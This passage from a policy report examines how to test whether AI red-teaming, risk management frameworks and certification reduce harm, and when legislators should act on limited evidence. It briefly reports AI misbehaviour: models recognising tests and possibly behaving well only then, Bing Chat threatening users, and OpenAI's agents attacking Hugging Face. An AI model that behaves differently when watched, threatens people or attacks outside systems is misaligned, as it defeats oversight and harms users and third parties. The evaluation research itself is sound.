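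Comparing existing products could make red-teaming look harmful, because developers may test their most dangerous systems most. Assigning the amount of red-teaming at random would avoid this problem. Suppose a vendor builds chatbots for 40 client companies and gives 20 of the chatbots, chosen at random, 200 hours of red-teaming instead of the usual 40. Independent reviewers then examine random samples of real conversations without knowing which chatbots had the extra testing. If 4% of responses are unsafe after the usual testing and 3% after the longer testing, the extra 160 hours reduced unsafe responses by an estimated quarter. This estimate will be too low if the vendor also uses what it learned from the extra testing to fix the other 20 chatbots.

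Data from real use are particularly valuable when models can recognise a test. OpenAI's playbook reports that in one test of deliberate underperformance, Apollo Research found moderate or stronger signs that GPT-5.5 recognised the test in 52% of its responses. The model still answered correctly, but another model might behave well only when it recognises a test.

### Red-teaming and the rule that requires it

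A vendor's lottery would measure the effect of red-teaming, but a legislator needs to know the effect of requiring it, which may be much smaller because many developers already red-team. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey of experts from AI companies, academia and civil society in which 98% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that leading AI companies should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models.

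Suppose ten developers would each have 10 incidents a year without red-teaming and 7 with it. Eight already do it, so the total is 76. A law that makes the other two do it equally well reduces the total to 70. In this example, red-teaming prevents 30% of a developer's incidents, but the law prevents only about 8% of the total.

The law could increase harm if its standard is lower than existing practice. Suppose all ten developers do only the legal minimum, and each then has 8 incidents. The total rises from 76 to 80, although every developer now complies. But a law could also improve on voluntary practice by making red teams more independent, giving them more time, or requiring developers to fix the problems that red teams find.

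### A trial of independence, time and the duty to fix

A regulator could test those three provisions on 240 vendors of consumer chatbots, using a separate lottery for each.

| Provision | Half of the vendors | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The vendor's own staff | An outside team that the regulator assigns |
| Time | 40 hours | 200 hours |
| What follows | A report to the regulator | A duty to fix every serious flaw and pass a retest before release |

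The lotteries divide the vendors into eight groups of 30, and each lottery allows a comparison of 120 vendors with the other 120. Every vendor would have to fix any flaw that could cause death or serious injury, so the third lottery applies only to lesser flaws.

Each red team searches a copy of the chatbot with ten planted flaws. If results within a chatbot have a correlation of 0.2, the trial has a slightly over 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of planted flaws found. Planted flaws can't be used to test whether the duty to fix works, because they are never in the product that people use. Other testers therefore spend the same number of hours on every released chatbot, without knowing its group, and count the serious flaws that remain. This count is a fair measure because the effort is equal and the lotteries tend to balance how faulty the products were to begin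 with.

The regulator should give both kinds of team the same access. If outside teams in the trial had less, they might find fewer flaws even if independence made them search harder. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outsiders often see real-world behaviour that controlled tests miss. But *Frontier AI Auditing* says that their access to frontier systems depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to sending queries.

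A duty to fix also gives vendors a reason to want fewer findings. Their own staff might search less thoroughly or classify serious flaws as minor. The duty would then lower the detection rate for planted flaws among internal teams but not outside teams. A trial of this size could detect such an interaction only if it were large.

There are too few frontier developers for the trial, but one developer could randomise which parts of a single model get outside testing. It might divide its tests into 30 risk areas, such as fraud or privacy. Its own staff would test all 30, and an outside team would also test 15 chosen at random. This would measure what the outside team adds at that company, but not how other companies would respond to a legal duty.

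### The "security theater" criticism

Some critics argue that companies use red-teaming mainly to reassure people. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six exercises, including tests of GPT-4 and Bing Chat, and found that they differed in purpose, methods and use of the results. The researchers concluded that presenting red-teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater", a display of protection that does little to protect people. They also accepted that companies might use red-teaming effectively in private. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) goes further and argues that "security theater" describes how companies acknowledge concerns about AI while announcing that they are already dealing with them.

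Neither work measured how many flaws red teams catch or how much harm they prevent. Both give good reasons not to be reassured when a company announces that it has red-teamed its model, but they don't show that the red team achieved nothing.

Microsoft's red team acknowledged the scepticism in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) and responded with lessons and case studies from its own work. Case studies can show that a red team finds real problems, but not how many it missed or whether the products would have been less safe without it.

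Other replies accept much of the criticism. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current practice focuses too much on models and too little on the products and social settings in which people use them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends copying cybersecurity teams, which start from what a realistic attacker would want and test the whole system. This approach sounds sensible, and a planted-flaw test could compare a team that uses it with one that tests only the model.

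Kaur agrees with the critics that many results lack precision but rejects the conclusion that safety tests are close to worthless. Suppose a model passes all 520 prompts in a test. This result is about 14 times as likely with a harmful response rate of 0.5% as with a rate of 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely with a rate of 0.05% as with a rate of 0.1%. The test can therefore provide good evidence about a common harm but almost none about a rare one. The calculation assumes that the prompts are roughly independent and represent real use, which is doubtful if developers have seen them before.

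### What companies disclose

Feffer and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises and found published, specific examples of harmful output from only three. All 38,961 attacks from one of those three were released. Companies had no common standard for reporting, and some withheld details they considered too dangerous to publish.

More recently, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It excluded red-teaming, a related kind of test. At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria, but seven others were not met by any report, even partially. For example, none stated what result would have changed the company's conclusion about the model's abilities.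 The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so typical reporting was probably worse.

OpenAI's playbook recommends that outside evaluators report the claim, version and safeguards they tested, how much time and computing power they used, and how they checked that the results were valid. A red team should also report its results on planted flaws and clean models, any overlap with a second team's findings, and what the developer changed. A company can publish all of this information without publishing an attack.

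Readers also need to know what limits the developer set. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR, which carried out the investigation, took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models (METR, 2026). If such a team reports no further problems, readers who know these terms can judge how many it could have found.

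## Testing risk management frameworks and certification

Risk management frameworks are harder to test than red-teaming, which is a single activity that an evaluator can observe, time and repeat. A framework covers dozens of activities, from writing policies to withdrawing a product, and each organisation decides how to carry them out. So far researchers have mostly measured what companies write and disclose about these activities. The closest evidence on whether such frameworks reduce harm comes from older standards for chemical plants, factories and computer security.

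### What the frameworks require

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, with four parts called functions. Under "govern", an organisation sets policies and decides who is responsible for AI risks. Under "map", it works out what a system is for and whom it could harm. Under "measure", it tests for those harms, and under "manage", it decides which risks to reduce and acts on them. NIST breaks the functions down into 72 desired results, such as having a way to keep an inventory of AI systems, and organisations choose which ones to pursue. The framework is voluntary, and NIST doesn't certify anyone for following it. NIST wrote that it would evaluate the framework's effectiveness, including whether AI systems become more trustworthy.

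ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers similar topics, but a company can hire an outside body to certify that it complies. The company must have an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, run internal audits and correct the failures it finds. An annex lists 38 controls. The company may leave out any it considers irrelevant if it explains why, and it chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. The certifier checks how the company manages AI, not whether any particular product is safe.

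Frontier safety frameworks rely heavily on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises a specific response if a model reaches a specific capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal form, in which the developer states how much risk it will accept, picks a measurable sign of danger, and sets a measurable standard for the safeguards. For example, if a model can break into 30% of simulated company networks, its safeguards must block 99% of test attacks before release. If the developer can't meet that standard, it pauses. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists other features that many frameworks share, including a schedule for testing, internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy.

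### Why a flexible framework is hard to test

Organisations can adopt the same framework in different ways, which makes its average effect hard to interpret. If 20 of 100 banks use the NIST framework to give a risk officer the power to stop a launch, and the other 80 only add a template that nobody reads, the average effect describes neither group. The average would also change if the next 100 banks split differently between the two approaches.

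Vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a company is following a framework. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that companies' danger thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit, and proposes a procedure for translating them into common numerical limits. Some thresholds have become vaguer. Google DeepMind used to define one by whether a model substantially accelerated AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. A later version refers only to substantial acceleration over "historical rates", so evaluators have no figure to check.

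The frameworks also change while researchers are studying them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and found that 75% of material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That share falls to just under half if the 173 commitments the developers added are also counted as changes.

For eight of the revisions, Zhu checked whether the developer's own summary identified the changes. The summaries failed to identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% if naming the general type of change is enough. They left out 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Zhu was the only human coder, and AI models did all the repeat coding. The codings agreed well on which commitments had weakened but less well on whether a summary had fully announced a change, so the 64% is less certain than the 75%.

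California's SB 53 may give developers a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be liable for up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. A developer can reduce that risk by keeping its promises or by making fewer of them. In the eight revisions Zhu examined, 78% of altered commitments became weaker before the law took effect and 72% afterwards. These figures don't suggest that the law sped up the weakening, but they cover only three revisions before it took effect and five after, and developers may have prepared for it early.

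The result of an evaluation can depend on which version of a framework the evaluator uses. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them on cyber tests. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. Evaluators should therefore save a dated copy of each version and report which one they used.

### What company scores measure

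Several groups score companies on their documents and disclosures. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frontier safety frameworks against criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave companies more credit for writing "we will" than "we may consider". Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that companies had kept eight promises they made to the US government, mostly in 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on what they disclose about their data, models and monitoring. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded companies on evidence collected up to June 2026.

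| Source | What it scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 frameworks on 65 criteria | 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), median 18% |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators | 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI), mean 53% |
| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | 13 companies on 100 indicators | Average of 40 out of 100 |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies on 37 indicators | F (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) to C+ (Anthropic) |

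None of these scores measures an effect, because none includes an estimate of what the company would have done without the framework or commitments. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 White House indicators. If it would have met 22 without signing, the commitments led it to meet only three more. Wang and colleagues found that the first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and they suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Their automated search also covered material from the start of 2023, but the first companies didn't sign until July, so some of the evidence could predate the commitments.

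A company can also pass an indicator without doing anything. Eight of the 16 companies passed the indicators on labelling AI-generated audio and images because they didn't make audio or image models. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their models' weights from theft, but some may have strong protections that they keep secret. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and finds it hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice.

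Even a detailed framework may be a bad one. Stelling and colleagues checked whether each framework contained certain commitments but didn't judge how good those commitments were, so a company could get credit for a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model. Companies may also break their commitments. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report those results.

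A company that adopted the best provision for each criterion from the twelve frameworks would score 51%, nearly three times the median. Stelling and colleagues suggest that doing so could make AI substantially safer, assuming that better frameworks are associated with lower risk. Nobody has tested that assumption, and twelve companies are too few for a strong test. The correlation between their scores and their later incident rates would have to be at least 0.58 to be statistically significant, and the true correlation would have to be about 0.73 to give an 80% chance of a significant result. Such a correlation could also arise because companies that are already more careful write better frameworks.

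Rankings depend on what the scorers count. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta's framework 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and other safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

Trends in scores can mislead too. The average in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers had replaced some indicators, made others stricter and added four companies. To measure how much disclosure declined, they would have to score the same companies on the same indicators in both years.

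Scores are still useful for finding promises specific enough to test. Stelling and colleagues hope that public assessment will push companies to improve, and researchers could test whether it does. In a future round, they could send each company suggestions on a randomly chosen half of the criteria and withhold the rest for a year. If scores rose more on the criteria with suggestions, the suggestions probably improved the documents. Researchers would need to check separately whether the companies' practices improved.

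### A simulated test of the NIST framework

In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (July 2026), Simons and Broniatowski report what they call a stress test of the NIST framework. All 120 responses came from GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, rather than from people. The model played four roles at a consumer lender: a top executive, a line executive, a middle manager and the owner of an AI system. A language model then scored the responses.

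Each prompt included the NIST framework, described one of two AI systems, and posed one of three problems, such as an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group. One system was a conventional model that scores the risk of a loan, and the other was a chatbot-like "copilot" that helps staff assess applications. The researchers generated five responses for each of the 24 combinations.

All 120 responses got full marks for understanding the role and turning the framework into suitable local tasks. Only 57 got full marks for "governance value", meaning the work would help the organisation see, decide or correct something. Twenty-two described a plausible way to reduce risk.

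| Simulated role | Responses with governance value, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Top executive | 30 |
| Line executive | 18 |
| Middle manager | 6 |
| System owner | 3 |

The gap between roles partly follows from the scoring rules. A response could get full marks only if it connected the problem to someone with the authority to act, which is easier for a simulated executive than for a simulated system owner. The very small p-values show that the pattern is unlikely to be chance variation in GPT-5.5's answers, but they do not measure how consistently real managers would behave. Simons and Broniatowski say they did not set out to predict real behaviour and recommend repeating the test with people.

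Every prompt in the study included the NIST framework, so the results can't show whether it improved the answers. Researchers repeating the study with real staff should give half of them the framework and the other half their company's existing guidance. People who don't know which group each response came from should then score the responses.

The simulation does suggest hypotheses worth testing. Seventeen of the 60 responses about the loan-scoring model described a plausible reduction in risk, compared with five of the 60 about the copilot. Simons and Broniatowski think this is because a scoring model has thresholds and error rates to adjust, whereas harm from a copilot may depend on how much staff rely on it. If they are right, real companies should find the framework more useful for scoring models than for copilots.

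Research with practitioners has mostly focused on obstacles. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which companies were adapting high-level frameworks, including NIST's, to their own procedures. But more than 100 of the 161 studies they reviewed reported that tools and policies for responsible AI were too general for practitioners' work. More than 120 mentioned that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than building and releasing AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that more organisations are adopting responsible AI policies, so the number with a policy may be growing faster than the number able to use one.

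### Evidence from older standards

Management standards in other fields are old enough that researchers have compared adopters with non-adopters. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, a programme that the US chemical industry's main trade association launched after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984. David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) examined ISO 9001, a standard for managing quality. A 2024 evaluation for the British government covered Cyber Essentials, a certificate for five basic protections against hacking, such as firewalls and prompt security updates.

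| Programme | Comparison group | Result | How far the comparison removed selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Chemical firms that did not join | Members improved their environmental performance more slowly | Partly, by adjusting for differences such as size and industry |
| ISO 9001 | Similar California employers without the certificate | Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not | Partly, by matching on recorded characteristics |
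| Cyber Essentials | Organisations without the certificate's controls | 92% fewer insurance claims | Hardly at all |

Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme, is a warning for voluntary AI frameworks. Its members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, but in the period King and Lenox studied, the programme had no outside checks or explicit penalties, so a firm could benefit from its reputation without changing much. Members improved slowly, but the programme may not be the reason. The firms that joined tended to pollute more than others in their industries, and they may have had older plants that were harder to clean up.

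Later research on the same programme had more mixed results. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. In a separate paper, they estimated that it reduced accidents by about 69%. To deal with selection bias in the accident study, they used pressure from pollution regulators, which made some firms more likely to join. This works like the free audit offer in an encouragement trial, and it is valid only if the pressure affected accidents solely by leading firms to join. If both estimates are right, an evaluator's verdict on the programme would have depended on whether they measured pollution or accidents. Firms may have had more reason of their own to follow the safety codes than to cut pollution, because an accident can shut down a plant.

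ISO 9001 is closer to ISO/IEC 42001, because both standards concern a company's procedures and rely on outside certifiers. Levine and Toffel studied nearly 1,000 California employers and found that firms certified to ISO 9001 were more likely to survive and had faster growth in sales and employment. Matching certified firms with similar uncertified ones can't show whether the certificate caused this growth, since an ambitious manager might both seek a certificate and expand the business. The study could also underestimate any reduction in injuries, because if the most dangerous uncertified firms went out of business, those left in the comparison group would look safer. Reducing injuries was never the standard's main purpose, so a small effect on them doesn't show that it failed to improve quality.

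The most impressive result, from Cyber Essentials, rests on the weakest comparison. Suppose uncertified organisations make 100 insurance claims for every 10,000 policies, and certified ones make 8. If the certified organisations were already careful and would have made only 10 claims without the scheme, it prevented 20% of their claims, rather than the 92% the comparison suggests. Claims are also an imperfect measure of attacks, because many small organisations get insurance along with the certificate and may be less likely to claim on a policy they didn't choose. The evaluation found that most certified organisations believed the controls protected them, but they couldn't know how many attacks they would have suffered without the controls.

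The British government could cheaply get a much better estimate of how much Cyber Essentials certification reduces breaches. In 2023 its National Cyber Security Centre began offering some small charities and legal aid firms free help to gain the certificate. When such an offer attracts more applicants than the budget can cover, officials could choose recipients by lottery and later compare breaches among those who were chosen and those who were not. A government that subsidises ISO/IEC 42001 certificates could do the same.

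### A trial of separate components

Responsible Care's mixed results are a reason to test a framework in parts. Suppose a large company wants to adopt a framework across 60 product groups, each of which plans about four AI releases a quarter. It divides the framework into four components:

| Component | Requirement | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | List who could be harmed before building the product | Redesign or drop the product |
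| Numerical threshold | Add a named safeguard if a test result passes a fixed level | Release with the safeguard |
| Independent approval | Get permission from a risk officer outside the product group | Delay or refuse the release |
| Monitoring | Review reports of harm every week and respond by a deadline | Repair, restrict or withdraw the product |

The company spends one quarter measuring under the old rules, then introduces the components over the next four quarters. A separate lottery for each component decides when each group starts it, with 15 groups starting each quarter. In the second quarter of the rollout, for example, 30 groups have the numerical threshold and 30 don't. The other components are spread roughly evenly across both sets of groups, so the difference between the two sets is an estimate of the threshold's effect.

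Each group enters its release plan in a decision log before the tests begin. Reviewers who don't know which components the group has then judge whether the company departed from the plan in a way that affected safety. They count every such change, whatever reason the managers give. If plans change in this way for 10% of releases without a component and 20% with it, the trial has roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes a correlation of about 0.1 between releases from the same group. Each component, including any new monitoring rules, applies only to products released after its start date.

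A changed decision isn't necessarily a better one. Since the log identifies the version that the group planned to release, outside testers can compare it with the version that customers got. A component's effect on the number of serious flaws is then approximately

extra share of releases changed × average number of serious flaws removed per extra change.

If independent approval changes an extra 10% of releases and removes two serious flaws each time, it prevents 0.2 flaws per release. If risk assessments change an extra 30% but remove only 0.1 flaws each time, they prevent 0.03 per release. The company should keep approval even though risk assessments change three times as many decisions. The researchers should also report cancellations and delays separately. Monitoring mostly acts after release, so for that component they should also compare how long serious flaws remain in use.

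Once every group has all four components, the company can test what certification adds. ISO/IEC 42001 lets it choose which parts of the business the certificate covers, so it could include 30 randomly chosen groups in the first year and the other 30 in the second. If the groups the certifier audits release no fewer flaws than the others during the first year, there is little sign that certification makes the products safer, though it may still win customers.

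A frontier developer releases too few models for this trial. It could instead test its revisions by having an independent reviewer apply both the old and new versions of its framework to each new model. If the old version would have required a pause and the new one allows release, the log would show whether the company had been preparing to pause before it changed the rule. If both versions require the same action for every model, the revision has probably made little difference so far. The reviewer can do this only where both versions are specific enough to apply, so replacing a number with a word like "substantial" makes the revision harder to test.

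## How strong the evidence must be before acting

A trial of a risk management framework can take more than a year, and a legislature has to decide what to do in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on limited evidence may adopt rules that don't work or do harm, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave people exposed to danger.

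The public debate about this dilemma has mostly concerned evidence that a danger is real, which is different from evidence that a particular rule reduces it. A government could be certain that chatbots help criminals write malware and still not know whether mandatory red-teaming would prevent this.

### The case for a high standard

In September 2024 California was arguing over SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models. Seventeen researchers, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, set out a position that runs roughly as follows:

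1. AI has benefits as well as risks, so a badly aimed law can do damage.
2. Scientists understand little about the risks or how to reduce them.
3. A major law passed without a clear understanding of the risk may therefore do more harm than good.
4. So "highly committal" policy should require strong evidence of the risk.
5. Meanwhile, researchers and governments should produce that evidence, through transparency, testing and reports of harm.

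The essay doesn't define "highly committal" or specify how much evidence would be enough. It proposes a blueprint that would pair possible future conditions, such as a model gaining a particular ability, with policy responses. People who disagree about whether a danger will arrive could still agree on what to do if it does.

The same 17 and three others were more specific in a 2025 article, which Stanford HAI introduces in *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*. They argued that governments should help produce evidence faster rather than just wait for it. Their proposals include requiring large developers to disclose more about their safety practices and protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith.

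### The case against waiting

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, writing that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, answered him, the 2024 essay and others who had made similar demands. Their argument also has five steps:

1. The available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, they fund or employ many of the researchers, and some harms are hard to measure or have never happened before.
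2. A high standard of proof will therefore lead governments to neglect the harms that are missing from the evidence.
3. Industries facing regulation have used calls for more research to delay it, as in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change.
4. Some rules produce evidence and cost little.
5. A lack of evidence is therefore a reason to pass those rules now.

For the first step, they cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. They also cite the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it. Nine successes are compatible with a disaster risk of up to 28% per launch.

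The historical argument is weaker than it looks because the danger turned out to be real in all four debates. A fair test would also include predicted dangers that never materialised, where demanding more evidence would have saved money. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 essayists had company ties that the essay didn't list. That is a reason to check the essay's argument carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument.

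*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested a small part of the claim about industry influence by examining 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that companies swamp regulators with technical information through comments alone. Companies could still shape the evidence by funding research or keeping their data private, which the study didn't measure.

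### Where the two sides agree

The fourth step depends on the distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules for AI, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules.

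Bommasani and colleagues demand strong evidence only for highly committal policy. They too favour transparency, and they suggest a register of capable models. Both groups would therefore support a duty to report incidents today but would want to know much more before a ban. They could still disagree about a rule stricter than reporting but short of a ban, such as an audit that a developer must pass before release.

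They might also disagree about how burdensome process rules are. Casper and colleagues call the risk of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible compared with the dangers of AI. But a process rule has to produce usable evidence to justify even a small burden. New York's hiring law is mostly a process rule, and after more than a year of enforcement nobody could tell which employers were breaking it.

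Some measures avoid much of the dispute because they would be useful even if AI turned out to be less dangerous than people fear. Better computer security also stops attackers who don't use AI. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls this kind of resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

### Putting numbers on the choice

Suppose a framework costs society $10 million a year. If it works, it prevents $40 million of harm a year; otherwise it prevents none. The government thinks the framework has a 40% chance of working and is considering costs and benefits over five years. The government could wait for another state's study, which will give it a conclusive answer in a year for free, or adopt the framework now and run an equally good study itself, which for simplicity is also free.

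| Choice | Calculation, in millions of dollars | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | | 0 |
| Adopt for good | 5 × (0.4 × 40 − 10) | 30 |
| Wait a year, then adopt only if it works | 0.4 × 4 × (40 − 10) | 48 |
| Adopt now, study it, and drop it if it fails | (0.4 × 40 − 10) + 48 | 54 |

Waiting is better than adopting the framework permanently because it avoids four years of paying for a framework that doesn't work. Adopting it while studying whether it works is better still, because the government also gets the first year's expected gain of $6 million.

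Health economists call this value-of-information analysis. *Coverage with evidence development for medical devices in Europe* explains that research is valuable to the extent that it improves the expected result of a decision, and that this value can be compared with the cost of the research. Here a study raises the value of adopting now from $30 million to $54 million, so it would be worth paying up to $24 million for one.

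The value of waiting depends on another state going first. If every state waits for another state's study, no study takes place. A state that then adopts the framework a year late, without having learned anything, gets $24 million.

Health services face the same choice with new treatments. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* distinguishes "approval with research", in which patients get the treatment while researchers collect more data, from "only in research", in which the decision waits for the data. *Decision uncertainty and value of further research* applied this kind of reasoning to an operation for complex aortic aneurysms. Because few patients need the operation, removing all uncertainty would have been worth only about £11 million in the UK, too little to justify a large, long trial. Most of the uncertainty was about deaths during or soon after surgery,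 which a short trial could measure. The study concluded that "only in research" would be appropriate.

### What changes the ranking

The table shows how the three choices compare when one or two of the assumptions change.

| Situation | Adopt for good | Wait for the study | Adopt and study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 | 48 | 54 |
| Chance of success is 20% | −10 | 24 | 22 |
| Legislature repeals a failed rule only half the time | 30 | 48 | 42 |
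| Firms pay $15 million at the start and can't recover it | 15 | 42 | 39 |
| Study gives the right answer 70% of the time | 30 | 26.4 | 32.4 |
| Repeal half the time, and a possible disaster in the first year | 38 | 48 | 50 |

The case for waiting is stronger when a rule is hard to repeal. If the framework fails and stays in force, it wastes another $40 million over four years. Adopting the framework and studying it is better than waiting only if the chance of repealing it after it fails is above 75%. Costs that firms can't recover also strengthen the case for waiting, since waiting avoids them if the framework doesn't work.

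If a study is weak, the government has more reason to act than to wait for the result. When the study gives the right answer only 70% of the time, waiting becomes the worst of the three choices, because the government gives up a year of expected benefit for an unreliable answer. When the study is right only 60% of the time, the government should ignore it, because even a negative result would lower the chance that the framework works from 40% to 31%, and adoption is worthwhile at anything above 25%.

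The last row adds a 1% chance, in the first year, of an irreversible $2 billion disaster that a working framework would prevent. This makes acting now worth an extra $8 million (0.4 × 0.01 × 2,000), which is enough to make adopting and studying the best choice even though repeal is uncertain. With a 0.5% chance of disaster, waiting would be best again. Nobody can accurately measure such a probability for something that has never happened, so people with the same data could reasonably disagree about what to do.

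The economist Charles Sims describes the same opposing forces in environmental policy. Irreversible damage is a reason for stricter rules, while sunk costs and political inflexibility are reasons for looser ones and often have the larger effect. A supporter of early AI regulation therefore has to consider both how bad a disaster would be and how hard it would be to repeal a bad law.

Adopting a rule can also end the chance to study it. *A method for addressing research gaps in HTA*, a paper on assessing robotic surgery, warns that early adoption often becomes a "research killer". Once a technology is in routine use, people are less interested in paying for evidence, and it is harder to justify withholding the technology from a comparison group. If adoption prevented further study here, adopting the rule and planning to study it would be worth only $30 million, the same as adopting it permanently.

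A pilot reduces both problems. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies that can deploy AI now, pilot it or wait. A pilot lets a company learn about its own circumstances before it commits. If a government applied the framework to a tenth of firms for a year, the expected value would be $48.6 million. That is slightly more than the value of waiting, and the estimate doesn't depend on another state's study. It is also more than the $42 million expected from full adoption when repeal is uncertain, provided the pilot ends if it fails.

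In the example, permanently adopting the framework is better than doing nothing if it has more than a 25% chance of working. The threshold falls to about 6% for adopting it for a year with a free, conclusive study, and to about 1% for a pilot with a tenth of firms. Real studies cost money and can be wrong, so these two thresholds would be higher in practice. But a government should still need much less evidence to test a rule than to make it permanent.

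### No evidence of an effect and evidence of no effect

Suppose two states study the same framework and estimate the harm it prevents each year.

| Study | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Small | $20 million | −$20 million to $60 million |
| Large | $2 million | −$2 million to $6 million |

Both intervals include zero, so neither result is statistically significant, and a newspaper could report both as "no evidence that the framework works". But the small study's estimate is halfway between what the government would expect if the framework works ($40 million) and if it fails (zero). The chance of success therefore stays at 40%, and repealing the framework because of this study would be a mistake.

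The large study is evidence that the framework isn't worth having, because even the top of its interval, $6 million, is below the framework's yearly cost of $10 million. The large study's interval is a tenth as wide as the small study's, and narrowing an interval that much usually takes about 100 times as much data.

A statistically significant result can also be a reason to repeal a rule. If a third study put the benefit at $5 million, with an interval from $3 million to $7 million, the framework would almost certainly prevent some harm, but less than the $10 million it has to prevent to pay for itself. It is therefore more useful to compare the interval with $10 million than with zero.

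Often nobody has done a study. The researcher J. Nathan Matias objects to telling people to distrust their own experience for lack of evidence "when that evidence is not being compiled", according to the University of Cambridge. He and Amy Orben propose a system of "minimum viable evidence", in which policymakers and researchers adjust how much evidence of harm they need before they start testing remedies. Panels of experts, affected people or members of the public could set the threshold.

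### Writing evaluation into a law

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. In the example where the legislature repeals a failed rule only half the time, a clause that ended every failed rule after the first year would raise the value of adopting and studying a rule from $42 million back to $54 million. But a busy or divided legislature may also let a good rule expire. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the probability of that happening lowers that value by $4.8 million, so waiting would be better if the probability were above 12.5%. Firms may also put off expensive changes if they expect the law to lapse, which would make it look less effective than it could be.

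The expiry date has to leave enough time to collect the evidence. If injuries take three years to appear in hospital records, legislators who vote after two years will know little more than they did at the start. A pilot needs an end date for the same reasons. If the law has to cover every firm eventually, legislators can instead randomly assign firms staggered start dates, as in a stepped-wedge trial.

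None of this helps if evaluators can't get the data. A data-access duty requires firms to keep specified records, including some from before the law took effect, and to give them to an independent evaluator. Without such a duty, a contract can prevent even a willing customer from testing a product. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school with its own AI governance experts that nearly bought an AI system under a licence forbidding any "test or review" of it. The company removed the restriction after last-minute negotiations.

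### What US law already requires

Ho was also one of the 17 essayists. He and his co-authors argue that federal agencies already have much of the legal authority they need to evaluate the AI they use:

- The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals, measure their results and compare the two.
- The Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to list the questions they need to answer and to plan evaluations of "significant" programmes.
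- Procurement rules let them demand prototypes and tests before they buy a product, and require them to check that it meets the contract.
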